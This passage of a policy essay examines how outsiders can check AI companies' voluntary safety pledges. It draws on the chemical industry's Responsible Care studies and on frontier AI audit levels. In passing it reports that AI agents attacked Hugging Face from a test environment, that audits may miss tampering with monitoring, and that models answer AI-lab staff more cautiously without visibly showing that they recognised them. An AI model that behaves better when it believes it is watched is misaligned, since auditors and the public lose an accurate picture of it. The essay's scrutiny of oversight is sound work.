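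The public still hasn't seen most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too. That is plausible, since details of how AI accelerates research would help competitors. But the company under review decided what to remove, and readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. They know that METR disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't check much of METR's reasoning.

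A second evaluator could read the unredacted version and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion and whether the redactions are reasonable. Competitors would learn nothing more, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

These reviews only partly fulfil Anthropic's promise under the accord. They show that Anthropic lets an outside body see internal data and publish criticism, which is more than the other five signers have shown since September. But METR assessed the pace of research and the accuracy of a report, while the accord calls for an assessment of whether controls, monitoring and detection work. A company could describe its rate of progress accurately and still fail to notice that a model had escaped from a test.

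It is also unclear whether the accord led to either review. In February 2026, seven months before it signed the accord, Anthropic promised outside review of some risk reports. The reviews are new, but they look more like follow-through on that promise than a result of the accord.

### The first dates

In early December the companies added some of the missing deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all six agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

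The plan for auditors is the clearest new step since the signing. Before December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, and nobody could show it was late. The January standards could also give auditors something to measure controls against. The White House announced the plan, which suggests that someone in the government is following up on the accord, which nobody did with the 2023 commitments.

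So far, however, these steps for carrying out the accord are only promises. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, months before the auditor examines anything. No signer appears to have named an auditor for the accord or published an assessment of its controls. There is also no clear public evidence that any signer has created a new internal team or designated a board committee because of the accord.

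### What to look for by September 2027

The accord's first anniversary is 29 September 2027. The table lists evidence that would show whether each layer exists by then. The companies chose the December and January dates. The other dates are not in the accord but allow a reasonable time.

| Date | Layer | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | External auditor | Each signer names its auditor and describes what the auditor will examine |
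| 31 January 2027 | Internal controls | The companies publish their control standards, with requirements specific enough to fail |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committee | Each signer names the committee and its members, and confirms that it has held its first review |
| 31 May 2027 | Board committee | Securities filings give the committee responsibility for AI safety |
| 30 June 2027 | Internal team | Each signer names the team's head and explains whom the team reports to and whether it can stop a release |
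| 29 September 2027 | External auditor | An auditor has finished an assessment, and the public can read its scope, its main findings and a description of anything redacted |

Securities filings are especially useful because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia usually describe their board committees each spring in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings. A checker can compare the 2027 versions with those from 2026 to see whether a committee's duties have changed or only the wording has.

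The accord doesn't require disclosure, so a signer that publishes none of this may still have all four layers. If four companies name an auditor and two don't, between four and six have one. The White House could find out the exact number by asking the other two for an auditor's name.

Internal controls are meant to prevent incidents, so checking them also requires tracking incidents. An outsider could list every known case after 29 September 2026 in which a signer's model accessed a system without permission, and note who found it first. The total alone could mislead, since a company that improves its detection may report more incidents at first. The controls are at least detecting failures if the companies' own monitoring finds most of the cases, but not if victims and security researchers find them first.

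## The chemical industry's pledge and whether it changed behaviour

By September 2027, outsiders may be able to tell whether the six signers of the White House accord have the auditors and committees it describes. They still won't know whether the companies would have set these up without the accord. Nobody appears to have answered that question for an AI pledge, but researchers spent about two decades studying it for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's pledge on safety and pollution.

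In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main trade association (now the American Chemistry Council) launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

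The pledge had many of the weaknesses of the AI pledges. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required certain procedures but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their grades. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

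A campaign group tried a simple check in 1992, phoning 192 members' facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the facilities phoned.

### The difference between two changes

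The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so many members could point to real progress. But Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

To separate the pledge from these other causes, researchers compare the change at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants over the same years:

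effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new federal law, cancels out. The table uses invented numbers to show how it works.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change in tonnes | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 100 tonnes | 70 tonnes | −30 | −30% |
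| Non-members' plants | 50 tonnes | 30 tonnes | −20 | −40% |
| Members' change less non-members' | | | −10 | +10 points |

The pledge seems to have cut emissions by an extra 10 tonnes, but members did worse than non-members in percentage terms. The unit matters whenever the two groups start from different levels, and percentages are often fairer when members own the bigger and dirtier plants, as they did in this industry.

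The calculation also assumes that members would have changed at the same pace as non-members if there had been no pledge, which nobody can check directly.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

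They then compared how fast firms were improving before and after 1990, allowing for differences such as size and type of business. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points and members' by only 1.7. The formula therefore gives 1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 points, so members fell behind.

This doesn't prove that the pledge made members complacent. King and Lenox suggest that the pledge may have helped non-members more, perhaps because campaigners and others paid more attention to firms that had stayed out. If so, the formula counts some of the pledge's benefits against it.

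In another test, King and Lenox measured each firm against others in its line of business and again found that members improved more slowly. The result was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with its own record, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They consider the evidence that members did worse to be weak, and are more confident that members did no better.

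### Who chose to join

Members and non-members also differed before the programme began. King and Lenox found that firms were more likely to belong if they were large, had well-known names or polluted more than others in their line of business. This is self-selection, in which companies decide whether to sign, often for reasons connected with the conduct researchers want to measure.

Self-selection can distort the result in either direction. A firm with a lot to hide may join to improve its reputation, and if it also finds pollution harder to cut, the pledge will look useless or harmful. Another firm may join because it has already ordered cleaner equipment and can keep the promise at no extra cost, in which case the pledge will appear to have caused cuts that the equipment would have produced anyway.

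In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less. Its Louisiana plant is then more likely to end up in the programme too, although nothing about that plant has changed. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. For firms with only one plant, they used other instruments, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the pledge existed.

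This early version of the study followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. Correcting for which companies had joined shrank the gap to about 5%, with a margin of error from 2% less pollution to 12% more. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kinds of companies that joined, rather than from joining.

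The final version, published in 2013, used a larger set of 3,278 plants and reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 4% a year. The estimate changed so much between versions that the exact figure calls for caution. Neither version found that members' plants cut pollution more than other plants on average.

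The instruments are valid only if what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it cut pollution in Louisiana, but large firms presumably share methods between their plants. The researchers' statistical tests found no sign of a problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument is valid.

Simple averages make the programme look much more successful. Between 1990 and 2000, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at the others. A few extremely dirty plants probably dominate those averages. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found some evidence that the programme worked better at dirtier plants, which may have had more to learn from other members, but they estimated that it significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants.

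### Accidents

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care is a study by the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013). *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. Their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* define these as work-related accidents that kill at least one person or put three in hospital.

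The size of the benefit is very uncertain. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme lowered the estimated benefit to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Even that reduction would save about $180 million a year.

They also estimate that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in the categories most closely related to the codes, compared with 2.99 for accidents of every kind. This is hard to explain, because accidents in those categories are included in the total and can't normally fall by more than the total unless other accidents rise. The exact numbers therefore probably depend heavily on the statistical model.

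A pledge could still plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. The industry created the programme because of an accident, so managers may have put safety first. Accidents also cost a company money and are hard to hide, whereas few neighbours can tell whether a plant's emissions fell by 5% or 10%.

The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

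Members may also have gained in ways that had little to do with their own conduct. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this spillover shrank once the programme existed. This gives companies a good reason to want a joint pledge, whether or not they plan to change their behaviour.

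### After outside certification

The association approved outside certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

Members had to pass audits of their headquarters and a sample of their plants by the end of 2007, then renew their certificates every three years. Researchers could then compare changes a second time, using 2005 as the dividing line. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna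 and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

The audit criteria may explain this. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado note in an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013) that companies had to show they had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The standard didn't set a level of emissions, so a plant could pass the audit and pollute as much as before.

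The draft also shows, with real data, how the choice of units can change the result. In a simple comparison, certification seemed to cut emissions by an extra 58,000 pounds per plant, but members' plants had started out dirtier and their percentage decline was no faster. Some signs of a benefit appeared in 2009 and 2010, so certification may work slowly, but the deep recession around those years could have affected the two groups differently.

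These studies tested what certification added to an existing pledge. They don't show what would have happened if the association had required audits from the start, or if the auditors had measured emissions.

### What an AI version would need

A similar study of AI companies would need a record of what they did before signing. In Wang and colleagues' scoring of the 2023 White House commitments, the July signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. Both averages come from after the companies signed, and the formula also needs each group's score from before. Suppose the July group would have scored 60.0% on the day it signed and the September group 35.6%. Both groups would then have improved by nine points, and the whole gap between them would have existed before they signed.

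Inflection's score suggests that who signed mattered more than when, although one company isn't enough to settle the question. Inflection signed in July but, unlike the rest of the July group, was not in the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the September average.

Researchers could still reconstruct part of the missing baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to documents that companies published before July 2023. But a company that signs a transparency pledge may start writing about things it already did, which would raise its score without any change in its conduct. King and Lenox similarly worried that members of Responsible Care might look dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

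Comparable companies that did not sign are harder to find. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed, so the September signers can't stand in for companies outside the pledge. Most leading American developers signed in 2023. xAI did not, but it was founded that year and had almost no earlier conduct to record. The chemical researchers had well over a thousand firms to compare, most of them non-members, so they could detect effects that could not be detected among 16 AI companies.

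Someone other than the companies should also measure the outcome. The chemical studies fell short of this because plants report their own emissions, though the law made members and non-members report in the same way. Product tests would be better for AI. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's March 2024 test of image generators covered three companies that had recently signed the election accord and one that had not. Repeating the same requests at the end of the year would have supplied all four numbers for the formula, although a single non-signer makes the comparison very weak.

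The September 2026 accord offers a better opportunity because researchers could compare its six signers with Amazon and Microsoft, which stayed out. California's safety law probably affects both groups, so much of its effect would cancel out. Researchers could use incidents discovered by victims or security researchers as the outcome. But with only eight companies, one serious incident could reverse the result. The accord would also look more effective than it was if the two non-signers already planned to do less.

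## What makes a joint pledge checkable

Estimating what a pledge changed requires knowing what its signers did. That information is poor for most AI pledges, but some have been much easier to check than others. The table compares how governments and companies designed eight of them.

| Pledge | Specific act | Deadline | Who must act | Reporting form | Outside access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
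| EU disinformation code, 2022 | Some, but the AI promises are weak | Reports twice a year | Each signer lists the commitments it accepts | Shared form | Yearly audits since July 2025 | Regulators can use a signer's record as evidence |
| White House commitments, 2023 | A few, such as publishing test results | None | Same list for all 16 signers | None | None | None |
| G7 code, 2023 | Few | None, but the OECD invites yearly updates | Any developer of advanced AI | Shared questionnaire | None | None |
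| Election accord, 2024 | Few | Expired at the end of 2024 | Same list for all 27 signers | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Same list for all 20 signers | None | Up to each company | None |
| Image-based sexual abuse commitments, 2024 | A few | None | Named companies for each promise | None | None | None |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Send frameworks and model reports to the regulator | Before a model goes on the market | Signers, by chapter | Reports to the AI Office | The regulator can demand documents and test models | Fines under the AI Act |
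| White House accord, 2026 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None in the text; companies added dates in December | Same list for all six signers | None | An auditor the company chooses | None |

"None" in the last column means the pledge itself has no penalty. A signer can still face a lawsuit for misleading the public, as OpenAI does in California.

The Seoul commitments were the easiest to check because signers had promised to publish a document by a set date. This was true even though the commitments had no reporting form, guaranteed access or penalty. The election accord's signers had three chances to report, but reports are of little use when the promise doesn't specify what a company has to do.

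Regular reporting dates seem to encourage people to check whether companies keep their pledges, as they did under the EU disinformation code. Naming the company responsible for each promise may matter less, since the image-abuse commitments do this and yet no public assessment of them seems to exist.

A pledge is also much easier to check when outsiders can observe the promised act, as journalists did when they tested AI labels by uploading content. For promises about internal conduct, the best evidence came from the few outsiders with access to internal records, and most of what they learned never reached the public.

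Eight pledges are too few to prove that any of these features caused better evidence. The EU codes combine reporting, access and legal consequences, so their effects can't be separated. Companies may also accept precise wording mainly for things they already do, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did with safety frameworks. The comparison is more useful for ruling things out, and it shows, for example, that a reporting form alone is not enough.

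### Better drafting

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations after scoring the 2023 White House commitments.

They want commitments to be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. An appendix could hold the details to keep the main text readable. The Seoul commitments were precise about what companies had to do but less precise about what would count as evidence that they had done it. A short list of what a safety framework must contain would probably have settled the borderline cases of IBM and Samsung.

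They also want commitments to target particular companies or one layer of the supply chain, such as companies that train models. They would then not have had to give companies automatic points for promises that didn't apply, and the election accord's graders would not have had to decide which promises a chip designer should keep.

Finally, Wang and colleagues want the public to be able to verify commitments. They suggest a standard report that matches each commitment to the company's actions, and they praise Anthropic's web page for doing this across several overlapping pledges. Such a report would make omissions easier to spot, but companies would still be reporting on themselves, as they do in the G7 questionnaire. For the public to verify commitments, the report would have to include evidence that outsiders could test.

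### The 2024 image-abuse commitments

Wang and colleagues consider one later pledge, against image-based sexual abuse, better drafted. The White House (2024) announced the commitments on 12 September 2024. Such abuse includes sexual images of children and intimate images of adults shared without their consent, whether or not AI made them.

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for others to use, promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from abusive images. All but Common Crawl also promised to stress-test their models against producing such images and to remove nude images from training data.

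This is better targeted than the 2023 text, because Common Crawl, which doesn't build AI models, made no promise about testing them. Wang and colleagues also point to the "differentiated obligations" of Meta and Microsoft, which reflect the different platforms they run. "Obligations" is too generous a word in Meta's case, because Meta was describing existing work and promised nothing new. In its entry, Meta says that it "continues to prohibit" the promotion of apps for making such images and that it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts involved in sextortion scams.

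When an announcement mixes promises with progress reports, it is harder to tell which companies promised what. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* counted Google and Meta among the notable absentees, although both appear further down the White House announcement. Engadget was right that neither was among the six companies that made promises about training data.

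The wording is only slightly more precise than in 2023. Removing nude images from training data is a specific act, but the companies promised to do it only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model", so each can decide when the promise applies. Outsiders also generally can't inspect the data. The announcement set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty.

Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of this kind of abuse, told The 19th (2024) that big technology companies had been making such resolutions for a decade while their platforms remained the main places where the images spread. The 2024 pledge gives her little reason to change her mind, because it would be very hard to show that a company had broken it.

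### Agreed metrics and a common fund

After grading the election accord, the Brennan Center recommended detailed guidance on what companies should report. It also wanted signers to pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society to supervise the auditors.

Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* proposed using the Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency standards for social media companies. Under these principles, a company should publish figures on how often it enforces its rules and how accurate its automated decisions are.

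Agreeing on metrics might have prevented some of the confusion over the election accord, such as Microsoft's conflicting figures for its training sessions. But a badly chosen metric, like TikTok's percentage for the videos it removed, can be worse than none. A company usually can't count the fakes it has missed, so someone else has to run a test with known fakes.

None of the eight pledges has had a common fund, so the cases can't show whether one works, but they do show why one might be needed. The Brennan Center had to accept companies' claims as true, and the signers of the 2026 accord choose their own auditors. Even so, paying for audits achieves little if the criteria are weak. In the chemical industry, for example, plants could pass an audit without cutting their emissions.

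### What an auditor can see

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). The same month, he and colleagues at AVERI and many other organisations published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines four levels of assurance that describe how much confidence an audit can support.

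| Level | Length | What the auditor may see | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually weeks | Several versions of a model, through ordinary requests, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Practices that differ from the documents; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
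| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, internal safety records and staff in several departments | Careless practice; favourable test results picked from many | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | About $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
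| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very rough. In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable, and the paper forecast that level 2 would be ready by mid-year. It recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 still need new technology, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing power.

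The right audit level depends on the promise. Suppose a company promises that only staff who need its model weights can access them. A level 1 auditor could read the policy, while a level 2 auditor could interview staff and look for exceptions.

The September 2026 accord calls for an auditor to assess whether controls operate as intended. That requires at least a level 2 audit, because a level 1 audit relies mostly on the company's own account of its practices. But the accord doesn't specify a level, so a signer could hire someone to examine one model for three weeks and announce that it has an external auditor.

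What an audit covers matters as much as how closely it looks. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can be accurate about a company's main product and still mislead people about the company, which may use riskier models internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, so an auditor who examined only the public version of ChatGPT would have had no reason to look at them.

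An audit can't show whether companies kept a vague pledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders have mostly measured how models behave instead of verifying particular claims, partly because companies haven't made claims specific enough to verify.

### Doubts about auditors

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if its proposals succeeded. AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. These interests are a reason to listen to auditors' critics, though they don't make the levels wrong.

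In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

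This is a serious problem for levels 3 and 4 too, since both keep auditors close to a company for a long time. That access lets them detect deception, but it also gives the company more time to win them over. Replacing the auditors every few years would help, although each new team would have to learn how the company works.

The model can also behave differently during an audit. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, while newer ones no longer visibly do so. An auditor may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, without any sign of the difference.

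Auditors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that auditors would examine, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

Even a good audit may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible AI work at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. A pledge could therefore require signers to fix what the auditor finds or explain publicly why they haven't, as the EU already requires of large platforms.

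### Who chooses, who pays and what the public learns

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends moving away from direct payment by the audited company, to remove the auditor's incentive to please a client. It lists insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies as other possible sources of funding, but doesn't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. It also says lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Many AI experts hold such shares, so this rule excludes some of the few qualified people.

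*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests that each large company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. No assessor could work with the same company indefinitely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give similar jobs to a new federal body, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would fund the body, but companies could choose whether to join. The companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out, which is also a weakness of voluntary pledges.

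Who picks the auditor matters more than who pays. If a neutral body picks the auditor and the company pays a fixed fee, the auditor has little reason to please the company. But an auditor picked by the company has to win its favour to get the job, even if a fund pays.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. That rule would improve on the election accord, where nobody could tell what a company's silence meant.

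Companies will still want to remove sensitive details. Amodei's plan lets Anthropic redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo says a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because some details are dangerous to publish, but his objection is stronger against letting the company alone decide what to remove. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests.

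### Rewriting one clause

The election accord's third commitment, to seek to detect deceptive AI content about elections, only suggests methods. A company that looked for fakes once and found none could claim to have kept this promise. Here is an invented replacement for the 2028 US election:

> From 1 September to 7 November 2028, each signer that runs a social network will label at least 80% of realistic AI-made fakes of candidates within 24 hours of posting. It will wrongly label no more than 2% of genuine recordings. A laboratory chosen and paid by the signers' common fund will measure both rates by posting 500 fakes and 500 genuine recordings on each network. The laboratory will publish every signer's results by 31 January 2029.

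The new clause has an act (labelling), a measure (the two rates), dates, a data source (the laboratory's posts) and a checker. The limit on wrong labels stops a network from passing by labelling everything. The clause applies only to social networks, since a company that makes voice-cloning software has no posts to label. It also leaves out fakes about when and how to vote, which the original covered.

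The number of test files matters because the result is only an estimate. If a network really catches 80% of such fakes, the margin of error with 500 files is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

With only 50 files, it would be about 11 points, and too many of the results would depend on luck. To avoid misleading voters, the laboratory should also, for example, have its fake candidates read out a weather forecast.

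#### Passing without helping voters

A network could pass this test honestly and still do little for voters. Suppose the laboratory posts its fakes straight from the generators, so 85% of them still carry provenance data. The network could then score 85%, without mislabelling any genuine recordings, by labelling every file that carries the data and ignoring the rest.

People who want to deceive voters can remove the data, for instance by recording the video from a screen. If only 10% of their fakes still carry the data, the network catches one in ten of the fakes that matter most.

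The laboratory could respond by removing the data from its own files. The network might then add its labels 23 hours after posting, when most viewers have already seen the video, or put them in a description that few people open. A longer clause could forbid both, but a company would probably find another loophole.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency for people to pursue a target at the expense of its purpose. It recommends fixed goals and changeable tests, which auditors keep private. The clause could require the test files to resemble the fakes voters are seeing, and let the fund's expert board update the files during the campaign. Companies would then know less about the tests they had to pass, so some might refuse to sign.

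### The costs of precision

Precise pledges may attract fewer signers, but the evidence for this is mixed. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at once, even though these required them to publish a framework by a set deadline. But several missed that deadline, so some may have signed because they expected few consequences for breaking the promise. Companies are probably more wary of precise promises that someone will check.

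A joint pledge is better with a few signers that keep their promises than with many that nobody can assess. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that if only careful companies accept audits, they bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. Drafters could reduce this problem by putting a few precise promises inside a broader text, so that companies can sign the general part and readers can see which of them also accepted the precise promises.

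Disclosure can also weaken security. If a network published the fakes its detector had missed, people could learn how to evade the detector. The rewritten clause avoids most of this risk by having networks release only the rates, after the election. Checking promises about model weights requires more protection, such as having auditors work at the company's offices on its own devices. These risks are a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but only a weak reason to withhold it from everyone.

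Competition law limits what rivals can agree to do. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that pooling money could raise concerns under it, and propose that an independent non-profit run the fund. Under the rewritten clause, the laboratory would deal with each network separately, so competitors wouldn't need to exchange plans or data. A joint promise to label fakes also seems much safer legally than a joint promise to delay new models, because a delay could deprive customers of products they want.

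Funding is the easiest problem to solve in theory. By *Frontier AI Auditing*'s estimates, level 1 audits of all six signers of the 2026 accord would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, and level 2 audits at least $6 million. The smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for one large company would cover either. Getting companies to pay after public interest has faded is harder. Signers could deposit two years of checking costs before their names appear on the pledge, while they still want the publicity.
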